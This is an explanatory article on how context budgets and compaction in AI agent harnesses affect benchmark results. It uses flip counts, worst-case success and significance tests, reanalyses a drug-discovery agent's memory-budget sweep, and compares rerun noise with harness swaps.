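# Checking task by task whether an AI agent's benchmark results depend on its context budget

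## Context budgets, and why an average can hide their effect

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file reader, a search function or a command line. At each step the model receives a text and writes either a tool request or a final answer. Ordinary software runs the requested tool and adds the result to the text for the next step. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of the coding agent GitHub Copilot, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 15 model calls per session, and more than 100 in the busiest tenth of sessions. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatically checked results. The headline figure is usually the share of tasks the agent solves.

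That share depends on both the model and the software around it, called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides what text the model sees at each step. (Benchmark builders also use "harness" for a different program, the one that runs a whole agent against test tasks.) The harness also rations the context window, which is the most text the model can take in one call. The window is measured in tokens, each of which is a word or a fragment of one.

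A language model retains nothing between calls, so it can use information from step 3 at step 40 only if the harness includes that information in the text it sends at step 40. The agent's state is the notes, summaries and history that the harness carries forward for this purpose. On a long task, these outgrow the space available and can't all be kept in full. A context budget is any limit on the prompt or on the state, and a failure at one budget may reflect that setting rather than the agent's ability. Someone choosing between agents, or judging whether an agent can do a dangerous or valuable job at all, needs to know whether the budget or the agent's ability caused the failure.

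To test whether an agent's results depend on its context budget, researchers run a budget sweep, in which they repeat the same tasks at several budget settings and hold everything else fixed. Most then publish the average at each setting. A finer check is to record each task's result at each setting.

### What fills the window, and what limits it

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, simulates a short session in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. About 7,850 tokens of system instructions, notes from earlier sessions, project conventions and tool lists load before the user types anything. The request adds 45 tokens, four file reads add 6,900, and one run of the test suite adds 1,200. Production traffic is similar. In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues attributed 48% of prompt tokens to conversation history, 28% to tool-call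 messages and 14% to the system prompt. Most of what fills the window is therefore the agent's own earlier work, and two tasks with equally short instructions can need very different amounts of that work.

Context budgets come in several units. The simplest is the size of the window, which the model's developer sets and an experimenter can lower by refusing longer requests. Most harnesses compact the agent's history before the window is full, by deleting, clearing or summarizing parts of it. The fill level at which this starts is called the compaction trigger. Other budgets limit the size of one part of the state. For example, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first. Others count entries, as in the open-source harness OpenHands, which compacts once its log reaches 80 events of any length.

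These units have no fixed conversion rate. Eighty events might be eighty one-line commands or eighty long files, so a limit on events most affects tasks with many small steps, while a limit on tokens most affects tasks with long documents. Two sweeps that both halve "the budget" may therefore affect different tasks.

### Default settings in current coding agents

Nobody has to build an exotic experiment to meet a context budget. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, collected the settings that deployed coding agents used as of September 2026:

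| Harness | Default point at which compaction starts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97% of a one-million-token window |
| Codex | 90% of the window |
| Cline | 90% of the window |
| Copilot CLI | 80% of the window |
| Gemini CLI | 50% of the window |
| OpenHands | 80 events |
| Pi | window size minus a reserve |

In a 200,000-token window, a 50% trigger fires at 100,000 tokens and a 90% trigger at 180,000. With the same model, a task that peaks at 150,000 tokens loses part of its history under the first setting and nothing under the second. The harnesses also differ in what they keep. Gemini CLI keeps the most recent 30% of the history and summarizes the rest, OpenHands replaces the older half of its log with one summary, and Claude Code keeps none of the conversation word for word.

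Liu and colleagues analyzed 13.5 million sampled Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. Only 7.8% of the sessions contained a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens and 37.1% of all model calls. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the prompt. Compactions clustered near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100% of the model's limit, and even a single model had several trigger points.

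*TraceLab* (2026), a smaller study of coding-agent traces, found at least one compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, a gap consistent with Codex's shorter context length. It counted only sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens as compactions.

A budget is binding on a task when it cuts something there. Copilot's budgets bind in few sessions, but those sessions account for close to half of the total volume of work. This matters for benchmarks because a benchmark average usually gives every task the same weight. Suppose compaction touched 7.8% of a benchmark's tasks and half of those went from success to failure. The average would drop by 3.9 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise, even though half of the long tasks would now fail. The Copilot telemetry does not record whether the user's job came out right, so it shows how common compaction is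 but not how many outcomes it changed.

### How a budget changes an outcome

The crudest way a context budget can affect a result is by ending the run. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in NVIDIA's open-source harness NOOA at budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, each a hard limit on request size. When a request was too long, the harness removed the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the run counted as a wrong answer, so wrong answers in this kind of data can include runs in which the model never got to answer.

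More often the budget removes information and the run carries on without it. Satish and colleagues distinguish several methods:

- Truncation drops the oldest messages and keeps recent ones intact.
- Tool-result clearing puts a short placeholder where an old tool output stood and leaves the surrounding steps alone.
- Summarization has a model rewrite the history in fewer words.

Each method loses different information. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary retains the user's requests, the files the agent examined or changed, the errors and their fixes, and the pending work. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The agent can still refer to a file it read earlier, but it no longer has the exact code.

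The same cut to the context can make an agent fail one task and have no effect on another, depending on whether the agent later needs what was removed and can get it back. It can reread a file that is still on disk, though this takes another step. It may be unable to recover an observation that it made only once, halfway through a configuration job.

A budget can also change what the model does before any context is lost. In the NVIDIA runs where models managed their own history, Devoto and colleagues sent a warning when the context neared its limit. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded by finishing up and returning an answer, while the other three models mostly compacted their history and continued. Some models also compacted far too early. Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget, but at about 84% when instructed to consider compacting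 only at 85%. The researchers call this "context anxiety". A budget that the model never reaches can therefore still change a result, at least when the model has some indication of how much room is left.

Context pressure is the ratio of the context a task needs to the context the budget allows. It differs from task to task under the same budget, so we should expect a budget to affect some tasks more than others. More pressure can sometimes help, because a long history makes it harder for a model to find and use the relevant parts. Cutting old material can therefore let an agent complete a task that it failed with its full history. A tighter budget can produce both gains and losses, which offset each other in an average.

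### Flips, turnover and net change

A flip is a task that an agent completes at one setting and fails at another. The table below shows a hypothetical agent's results on ten tasks at two context budgets, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
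| Small budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 10 |

The agent scores 60% with both budgets, but it solves tasks 5 and 6 only with the large budget and tasks 7 and 8 only with the small one. Switching from large to small therefore loses two tasks and gains two. Turnover, the number of tasks gained plus the number lost, is four. Net change, the number gained minus the number lost, is zero, and comparing the average scores shows only the net change.

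How much turnover can a pair of averages conceal? Let the agent solve *a* of *n* tasks at one budget and *b* at the other, and let *k* be the number that it solves at both. Then *a* − *k* tasks succeed only at the first budget and *b* − *k* only at the second, so

flips = *a* + *b* − 2*k*.

The overlap *k* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*, which makes the fewest possible flips |*a* − *b*|. It also cannot fall below zero, nor below *a* + *b* − *n*, because two sets of successes that together outnumber the tasks must share some. Putting in the smallest possible overlap gives the upper bound:

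|*a* − *b*| ≤ flips ≤ min(*a* + *b*, 2*n* − *a* − *b*).

In the ten-task example, the number of flips can be anywhere from 0 to 8. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a fall from 50 successes to 45 could involve anywhere from 5 flips to 95. The range is narrower when the agent solves nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. With 95 successes at both budgets, for example, at most 10 tasks can flip. So an average is least informative about individual tasks when the agent solves around half of them. This is inconvenient because benchmark designers generally want tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the agents they compare.

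The bounds give only the range of possible values. Finding the actual number of flips requires the per-task results, and that number includes rerun noise, the flips that occur when the same setting is run again.

The measure comes from work on model compression, where engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question. Across six compression schemes and seven question-answering benchmarks, accuracy changed by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. The paper's measure excludes answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

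They also explained why the two directions nearly balanced. When a model answers wrongly, it tends to favor its answer over the next option by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 4-bit precision, 13.2% of the incorrect answers on the MMLU exam questions changed, compared with 5.0% of the correct ones. In a multiple-choice test, a changed wrong answer has a fair chance of becoming right. The same way of counting applies to context budgets, but this explanation of the balance may not, because agents don't choose from a short list of options and their errors build up over many steps.

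Dutta and colleagues believed they were the first to identify flips from compression. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, traces the idea to earlier work. Researchers had studied "churn", the disagreement caused by retraining a model, since 2016, and in 2021 others defined both "negative flips" and "label loyalty", a flip rate for compressed versions of the language model BERT. Felicio counts more finely, recording a flip whenever the model's most probable next token changes, but for an agent run under different context budgets, the natural unit is the whole task.

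### Average and worst-case success

With more than two budgets, a list of pairwise flips soon becomes unwieldy. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent design and evaluation, defines two summaries that still use the per-task results. Let there be *N* tasks and *M* settings, and let *s*(*i*, *m*) be 1 if the agent solves task *i* at setting *m* and 0 otherwise. Then

average success = (1 / *NM*) × the sum of *s*(*i*, *m*) over all tasks and settings,

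worst-case success = (1 / *N*) × the sum over tasks of the smallest *s*(*i*, *m*) for that task.

Xu wrote these formulas for disturbances such as noisy instructions or unreliable tools, and lists performance under token caps separately, without a formula. With a small change, replacing disturbances with budgets, a task counts toward worst-case success only if the agent solves it at every budget in the sweep.

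In the ten-task example, average success is 60% (12 out of 20), but worst-case success is 40%, since only tasks 1 to 4 succeed at both budgets. With two settings, the gap between these figures is exactly half the flip rate. Here four of the ten tasks flip, so the flip rate is 40% and the gap is 20 points. With more settings this relation no longer holds, but a wide gap still means that many successes depend on the budget or on chance. Adding settings can lower worst-case success but never raise it, because each task then has to succeed at more settings. Worst-case success in a sweep over five budgets, such as one that researchers ran on a drug-discovery agent, is therefore not directly comparable with that in a sweep over two.

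### A few sensitive tasks, or many unreliable ones

Suppose that the average really does fall when the budget shrinks. Two quite different patterns can lie behind the drop. In concentrated sensitivity, a few tasks carry the whole effect and the budget leaves the rest alone. Here an invented agent attempts five tasks ten times each, and the cells give its successes:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
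|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 of 50 |
| Small budget | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 36 of 50 |

In broad fragility the effect spreads over many tasks, each of which becomes somewhat less reliable:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 of 50 |
| Small budget | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 36 of 50 |

Success falls from 90% to 72% in both tables, but the two results call for different responses. In the first, a developer can look through the record of task E for what the harness cut, then protect that material or give such tasks a larger budget. In the second, the smaller budget is a poor choice for all five tasks, so fixing one would not be enough.

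One attempt per task would hardly distinguish the two agents. At the small budget, either agent would most often fail one or two of the five tasks, and their pass/fail results could be identical. Over repeated runs, the first agent would keep failing task E, while the second would fail different tasks from one run to the next.

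## A drug-discovery agent under five memory budgets

In *Constraint-Aware Corrective Memory for Language-Based Drug Discovery Agents*, Sun, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran an agent called CACM on 30 tasks under five memory budgets and named every task whose result changed. CACM succeeded on 28 tasks at every budget. On the other two, it succeeded at some budgets and failed at others. They concluded that budget sensitivity was concentrated in a few harder tasks, and their tables give enough detail to test that conclusion by hand.

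### Thirty protein targets and ten iterations

The tasks come from a benchmark for an earlier agent. In *LIDDiA*, Averly, Baker and colleagues (2025) picked 30 human proteins, which drug developers call targets, that play a part in major diseases, half of them in cancers. Each target had to have known drugs and a measured structure with a small molecule in its binding pocket. The agent has to design new molecules that should fit the pocket. Everything happens in software.

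A run succeeds if the agent returns a set of at least five molecules that meets a list of requirements. For KIT, one of the cancer targets, the requirements were:

- a docking score below −7.77 (a simulated estimate of binding, where lower means stronger);
- a drug-likeness score above 0.43;
- a synthetic-accessibility score below 2.77 (lower means easier to make);
- a score of at least 3.19 on Lipinski's rules of thumb for drug-like molecules;
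- novelty of at least 0.80, which is one minus the similarity to the closest known drug for the target;
- diversity of at least 0.80, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of molecules in the set.

The first four thresholds are averages over the known drugs for each target, so they vary by target. The novelty and diversity thresholds are the same for all 30 targets. Sun and colleagues apply the per-molecule thresholds to the weakest molecule in the set. A set of 100 molecules fails if even one binds poorly, so the agent has to discard weak molecules as well as find good ones.

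CACM gets at most ten iterations per target. In each, a language model (DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner) chooses one of three actions. Generate produces about 100 new molecules for the pocket, Optimize alters existing molecules to improve chosen properties, and Code filters or combines sets the agent already has. Ordinary software then checks the result. If the set passes, the run ends. Otherwise, a second model call diagnoses the failure, and the harness adds the diagnosis to the state for the next iteration. LIDDiA instead appends its full history. With the same model and chemistry tools, CACM solved all 30 targets and LIDDiA solved 22.

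### Three memory channels and six budgets

CACM's state has three channels. Static memory describes the task, including the requirements and the shape and chemistry of the pocket, and doesn't change during a run. Dynamic memory summarizes the sets of molecules found so far and lists the latest actions. Corrective memory holds the diagnoses of earlier failures.

Sun and colleagues print the 2,389-character state for KIT after three failed actions. According to its corrective channel, weak binding is the main problem, the current set already contains 24 molecules that pass every individual threshold, and the agent should filter that set with code.

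Six budgets limit this state:

| Budget | What it limits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| K_d | Summaries of molecule sets in dynamic memory | 4 entries |
| W_d | Recent actions in dynamic memory | 3 entries |
| K_c | Diagnoses in corrective memory | 3 entries |
| B_s | Length of static memory | 1,400 characters |
| B_d | Length of dynamic memory | 1,800 characters |
| B_c | Length of corrective memory | 1,200 characters |

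The harness selects entries by fixed rules, puts them into a template and cuts off any text beyond the character cap. No model writes a summary at this stage, so changing the budget changes the state predictably.

These budgets are much smaller than those of coding agents. The average state at the default setting is 1,572 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, while the coding agents described earlier start compacting at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The CACM sweep tests how much a harness can trim from a short briefing, so it provides little evidence about how a model performs when its window is nearly full.

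### Five settings and two flips

Sun and colleagues built four variants of the default memory budget. The tight_chars variant lowered all three character caps, while rebalanced_chars gave dynamic memory more room and the other two channels less. The compact_counts variant kept fewer entries than the default, and wide_counts kept more. The model, tools, targets and iteration limit stayed the same.

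| Setting | K_d, W_d, K_c | B_s, B_d, B_c | Targets solved | Mean iterations | Mean size of final set | Mean state length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 4, 3, 3 | 1400, 1800, 1200 | 30 | 3.07 | 5.00 | 1,572.2 |
| tight_chars | 4, 3, 3 | 900, 1200, 700 | 29 | 3.47 | 8.17 | 1,318.0 |
| compact_counts | 2, 2, 2 | 1400, 1800, 1200 | 29 | 3.50 | 8.90 | 1,613.4 |
| wide_counts | 6, 5, 5 | 1400, 1800, 1200 | 30 | 3.17 | 5.53 | 1,580.0 |
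| rebalanced_chars | 4, 3, 3 | 1000, 2200, 1000 | 29 | 3.43 | 8.17 | 1,498.4 |

The three settings with a failure all score 96.7%. The results for individual targets separate them:

| Target | default | tight_chars | compact_counts | wide_counts | rebalanced_chars | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| PTGS1/COX1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |

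DRD2 is a dopamine receptor, and PTGS1 is the enzyme better known as COX1. The failed runs used all ten iterations without producing a set that passed.

Average success over the 150 runs is 98% (147 of 150), and worst-case success is 93.3% (28 of 30). When an agent solves 29 of 30 tasks at each of two settings, the bounds from the previous section allow zero to two flips, and both extremes occur here. Switching from tight_chars to rebalanced_chars flips no tasks, because COX1 is the only task that fails in both. Switching from tight_chars to compact_counts flips two, gaining COX1 and losing DRD2.

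Sun and colleagues concluded that the budgets affected only "a very small number of harder targets" and not the benchmark as a whole. They made "a moderate stability claim" that CACM's gains don't depend on one carefully chosen configuration. They acknowledged that overly aggressive compression can slightly weaken performance on a few targets.

The data support the stability claim better than the concentration claim. No variant lost more than one target, so CACM kept its advantage over LIDDiA at every budget tested. But the sweep contains only three failures, which can affect at most three targets. At least 27 of the 30 targets would therefore look unaffected whether the underlying weakness was confined to a few targets or spread thinly over all of them.

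### Which budgets cut anything

To see which budgets were binding, compare the average length of each channel, as Sun and colleagues report it, with its cap:

| Setting | Static: mean / cap | Dynamic: mean / cap | Corrective: mean / cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | 601.2 / 1400 | 241.2 / 1800 | 729.8 / 1200 |
| tight_chars | 601.2 / 900 | 264.8 / 1200 | 451.9 / 700 |
| compact_counts | 601.2 / 1400 | 233.0 / 1800 | 779.3 / 1200 |
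| wide_counts | 601.2 / 1400 | 256.9 / 1800 | 721.9 / 1200 |
| rebalanced_chars | 601.2 / 1000 | 262.8 / 2200 | 634.4 / 1000 |

The static cap had no effect. Static text doesn't change during a run, and it averages 601.2 characters whether the cap is 900, 1,000 or 1,400. If the lowest cap had shortened the text for even one target, the average would be lower at 900.

Dynamic memory averages between 233 and 265 characters, and the caps are 1,200 or more. Individual states are also unlikely to reach the caps, judging by the KIT example, whose dynamic channel held three set summaries and three actions in 596 characters. A fourth summary of similar length would bring it to about 800 at most, well below the lowest cap.

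Only the corrective cap seems to limit the length of its text. Corrective text averages 729.8 characters at the default cap, and 634.4 and 451.9 at the smaller caps. In all five settings, the average is between 60% and 65% of the cap. If the cap were not limiting the text, the average would have stayed the same when the cap fell from 1,200 to 1,000.

Even at the default setting, the cap on corrective memory probably cut something on most targets. Corrective memory has nothing to record before the first action, so in a run of *k* actions it can hold text in *k* − 1 of the *k* states given to the model. Under the default, CACM had solved 18 targets by iteration 2, 27 by iteration 4, 28 by iteration 6 and all 30 by iteration 8. If this memory were full whenever it held any text, these run lengths would give an average of about 61% of the cap, which matches the reported average of 61%. In the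 KIT example, the corrective text is 1,195 characters long, five short of the cap.

The lower cap may not have removed much that mattered. The corrective text for KIT contains the same diagnosis twice, so the cap could have cut a good deal of it without losing any information. Still, this is the best evidence of robustness in the sweep, because the harness reduced an apparently full channel from 1,200 characters to 700 and CACM still solved 29 of 30 targets.

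The limits on entries affected fewer targets, because each iteration adds only one action, one set of molecules and at most one diagnosis. At the default limits, no entry can drop out before the fifth action, and only three targets needed one. For the other 27, wide_counts raised limits that the run never reached. It was close to a rerun of the default, so its score of 30 out of 30 adds little evidence that the agent tolerates different budgets.

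The two-entry limits in compact_counts take effect from the fourth action. The default runs took 92 iterations in total (30 × 3.07). Given the counts above, at least seven of the nine targets solved at iteration 3 or 4 must have needed the fourth. Ten to twelve targets therefore ran long enough for the lower limits to apply. On the other 18 or more, compact_counts gave the model the same kind of state as the default did.

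The settings thus differ less in practice than their names suggest. The extra room for dynamic memory in rebalanced_chars went unused, so that setting amounts to a mild cut in corrective memory, and tight_chars is a stronger cut in the same channel. The average state under compact_counts was 41 characters longer than the default's, because dynamic text shrank by only 8 characters while corrective text grew by about 50.

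COX1 failed in exactly the two settings with a lower corrective cap. Five settings form ten possible pairs, so two random failures would match that pair one time in ten. The match is suggestive but weak evidence, especially since nobody predicted the pattern before seeing the results. DRD2's failure in the only setting that kept fewer entries is weaker evidence still, because a single random failure would land there one time in five. Sun and colleagues report one outcome per target and setting, so either target's change in outcome could be random variation between runs.

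In both failed COX1 runs, the agent may have ended with a large set of molecules that it had not filtered down. Under both tight_chars and rebalanced_chars, the final sets average 8.17 molecules, or 245 in total, which is exactly what 29 successful sets of five and one failed set of 100 would give. The corrective channel recommended filtering for KIT, and a truncated diagnosis could plausibly have lost such advice. Checking this would require the logs for COX1, but the paper includes states only for KIT.

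The same arithmetic weakens the researchers' secondary suggestion that limits on entries matter somewhat more than modest changes to character caps. They cite the larger final sets under compact_counts (8.90 on average), but one failed set of 100 would account for most of that increase. The remaining difference between 8.90 and 8.17 is 22 molecules over the whole benchmark, and wide_counts returned 16 more than the default without failing any target.

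### Testing for a difference between settings

Cochran's Q tests whether several settings have the same success rate when an agent attempts the same tasks at all of them. With *k* settings,

Q = *k*(*k* − 1) × *S* / *R*.

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each setting's number of successes and the mean number of successes per setting. *R* is found by multiplying, for each task, the number of settings in which the agent passed it by the number in which the agent failed it, then adding up the products.

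The five settings have 30, 29, 29, 30 and 29 successes, with a mean of 29.4. Two settings are 0.6 above the mean and three are 0.4 below it, so

*S* = 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² = 1.2.

Each target that passed everywhere contributes 5 × 0 = 0 to *R*. DRD2 contributes 4 × 1 = 4 and COX1 contributes 3 × 2 = 6, so *R* = 10. Then

Q = 5 × 4 × 1.2 / 10 = 2.4.

The usual comparison of Q with a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, here 4, gives a p-value of about 0.66. If the settings were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about two times in three.

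This result is not evidence that the budgets make no difference. The 28 targets that passed under every budget don't affect Q, so the test depends only on DRD2 and COX1. WaveMetrics, a maker of data-analysis software, advises using the chi-square approximation only when the table has more than 24 entries. The full table has 150, but only the ten for DRD2 and COX1 affect Q.

Only two targets flipped, so the exact distribution of Q is easy to work out. DRD2's one failure could fall in any of five settings and COX1's two failures in any of ten pairs of settings, which makes 50 arrangements. Q is 2.4 in the 30 arrangements where the failures fall in three different settings, and 6.4 in the 20 where DRD2 and COX1 fail together in one setting. The observed value, 2.4, is the smallest possible, so the exact p-value is 1. No arrangement of these failures could have produced a significant result,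 because even 6.4 is below 9.49, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

The test could have detected a larger effect. If three targets had failed only under tight_chars, Q would have been 12, with a p-value of about 0.02. With 30 tasks, the test can therefore detect a setting that causes three of them to fail, but not one that causes a single failure.

Two of the 30 targets (6.7%) flipped somewhere in the sweep, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Budget sensitivity could therefore be rare, or it could affect more than a fifth of similar targets, which most people would not call concentrated. The interval assumes that the 30 targets are a random sample of a larger population. Averly and colleagues selected them by hand for their medical importance and the availability of data, so the real uncertainty about other targets is greater.

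### Whether the flipped targets are harder

"Harder" needs a measure of difficulty other than the flips. Otherwise the claim is circular, because any target that failed would count as hard.

In the original benchmark results, Averly and colleagues give DRD2 as an example of a target on which LIDDiA succeeded, which suggests that it isn't among the hardest. Their examples of failure are PIK3CA, MET and ADRB2, where LIDDiA used all ten actions without finding enough high-quality molecules that differed enough from each other. They suspected that these targets' pockets might accept only a few molecular shapes. CACM solved all three at all five settings. The comparison isn't decisive, since LIDDiA ran on a different model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a target can be hard for one agent and easy for another. But it doesn't support the idea that an agent fails on the benchmark's hardest targets first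 when its budget is cut.

The number of iterations that CACM needed at the default setting would be a better measure of difficulty. Two targets succeeded only after iteration 6, but Sun and colleagues don't identify them. If they were DRD2 and COX1, "harder" would fit well, since a small setback could push a run that already needs seven or eight iterations past the limit of ten.

For DRD2, the missing number could show more than how hard the task was. It could also rule out the memory limits as the reason the default and compact_counts runs diverged. The two settings produce the same kind of state until the fourth action. If CACM solved DRD2 within three actions at the default setting, the lower limits had not yet removed anything when the default run succeeded, and the runs would have diverged for some other reason, such as randomness in the model or the chemistry tools.

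The benchmark took 92 iterations in total under the default budget, 104 under tight_chars, 105 under compact_counts, 95 under wide_counts and 103 under rebalanced_chars. COX1's failed run under tight_chars used ten iterations, which explains only part of the increase of 12 over the default. If COX1 was a hard target that needed seven or eight iterations at the default, its failure explains two or three of the extra 12, and the other 29 targets together took nine or ten more. If COX1 was an easy target that needed only two, its failure explains eight, and the other targets together took four more.

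The two halves of the researchers' conclusion are in tension, because the harder COX1 was to begin with, the more the tighter budget appears to have slowed the other targets, all of which still count as successes. The same problem arises with DRD2 under compact_counts, where the total rose by 13. Some of this slowdown may be noise, since wide_counts took three more iterations than the default without losing a target. Iterations per target would still be a more sensitive measure than success or failure, because they can show a target going from three iterations to six, well before it reaches the limit.

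### Starting from a perfect score

CACM solved all 30 targets at the default setting, so a different budget could only lose targets. When one of two settings has a perfect score, the upper and lower bounds on the number of flips both equal the difference between the scores. A target-by-target comparison with the default therefore identifies any target a variant lost, but the average scores already give the number of flips.

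A ceiling also hides differences among the successes. In a single pass, a target that CACM would solve 99 times in 100 and one that it would solve 7 times in 10 can both score 1. The tighter budgets could therefore have made CACM less reliable on several targets without causing more than one failure. A harder version of the benchmark, with stricter thresholds or fewer iterations, would leave room for scores to rise or fall. Sun and colleagues note that the current tasks are short and show only part of the benefit of structured memory.

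The two flips also bear on the study's main experiment, in which Sun and colleagues removed parts of CACM. Without compression of dynamic memory, the agent solved 29 targets instead of 30. They present this, together with slightly longer runs and larger final sets, as evidence that compression keeps the model's context focused. But changing a character cap or an entry limit while compression stays on also lowers the count to 29. The one-target gap is therefore no larger than the effect of an arbitrary budget choice, and the longer runs (3.40 iterations on average) are also within the range of the budget variants.

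The larger gaps are more convincing. CACM solved 25 targets when it kept corrective memory but stopped selecting the most important diagnoses, and 26 when it used the diagnoses without storing them. LIDDiA solved 22. The full version of CACM solved every target, so it won on all eight targets where its result differed from LIDDiA's. If each difference were equally likely to favor either side, the chance of all eight favoring the same side would be 1 in 128. For a gap of four targets, the chance would be 1 in 8, and for a gap of one it is always 100%.

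## How many tasks flip when nothing is changed

Sun and colleagues ran each of their 30 targets once at each memory budget, and two targets flipped. To judge whether the budgets caused this, we need to know how many targets would have flipped in five runs at the default budget. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some targets usually flip even when the budget stays the same. Flips across budgets are evidence of a budget effect only if there are more of them than reruns at a single budget would produce.

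### The chance of a flip between identical runs

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt and that attempts are independent. Two single runs disagree if the agent passes and then fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or fails and then passes, which has the same probability. So

chance of a flip between two single runs = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 50% when *p* is one half.

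One way to reduce the noise is to run each task three times per setting and take the majority verdict. The agent succeeds three times with probability *p*³ and exactly twice with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the majority verdict is a success with probability

*m* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³,

and two such verdicts disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*).

In a sweep with *k* settings and one run at each, a task avoids flipping only if the agent passes every time or fails every time. Therefore

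chance of at least one flip in *k* single runs = 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success probability *p* | Two single runs | Two majority-of-three verdicts | At least one flip in five single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 22.6% |
| 0.90 | 18.0% | 5.4% | 41.0% |
| 0.70 | 42.0% | 33.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 93.8% |

The table is symmetrical, so a task the agent solves 5% of the time flips as often as one it solves 95% of the time. Majority voting removes most of the noise from tasks with consistent results, but it helps little when the solve rate is 70% and not at all when it is 50%. Even if the budget has no effect, a sweep over five budgets will turn up many more "sensitive" tasks than a sweep over two.

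The same formula shows how far the average moves by chance. Between two runs with identical settings, each task adds one to the number solved, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged. Gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected change is zero and the variance for one task is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same as its chance of flipping. Summing over all tasks, the variance of the net change equals the expected number of flips. If a rerun flips about 16 tasks, the number solved typically changes by about four (the square root of 16).

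### Could chance explain the drug-discovery flips?

If the budget had no effect, an agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would flip an average of about 1.5 out of 30 tasks across five settings (30 × 4.9%), and one with a 95% chance would flip about 6.8. At CACM's overall success rate of 98%, the average would be 2.9, slightly more than the two targets that did flip.

DRD2 and COX1 together failed three of their ten runs, as expected if each run had a 70% chance of success regardless of the budget. At that rate, a target has an 83% chance of flipping at least once in a five-setting sweep. Both targets would pass at the default setting 49% of the time, so chance could also explain the default's perfect score.

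This shows that chance could explain the result, but doesn't establish that it was the cause. The 70% comes from the same ten runs, on targets chosen because they failed, and ten runs are compatible with any rate from about 35% to 93%. There is also weak evidence that some targets are less reliable than others. COX1 failed twice, and if three failures were spread at random among 150 runs, two or more would fall on the same target only about 8% of the time. But an unreliable target isn't necessarily sensitive to the budget. Repeated runs of COX1 at the default budget would help distinguish the two.

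*AgentLens* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of scenario and user persona. Fifteen combinations passed the formal check of the result in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall quality index, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. If someone had labeled these runs as five different context budgets, half the benchmark would have looked budget-sensitive. The paper describes the variance as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but half of the combinations were unstable. The researchers deliberately chose a mid-range model to expose variance, so agents that pass or fail nearly everything should flip less.

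### Changing the harness compared with running it again

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both rerun noise and the effect of switching harnesses, a much larger change than altering the context budget. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in Python repositories. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, several file tools and automatic compaction. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and no compaction.

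Of the 492 tasks that worked in the study's setup, all seven models attempted the 45 that annotators had rated hardest, at more than an hour of human work each. Four models also attempted the other 447. Every model was rerun at least once with nothing changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran twice in each harness on two other benchmarks, one for spreadsheet editing and one for data analysis.

| Tasks | Flips after a rerun | Flips after a harness swap |
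|---|---|---|
| 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, all models (median) | 13% | 13% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6.3–7.6% | 6.9–7.8% |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.8–5.8% | 4.6–5.4% |
| DABstep data analysis, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0–17.3% | 17.0–18.7% |

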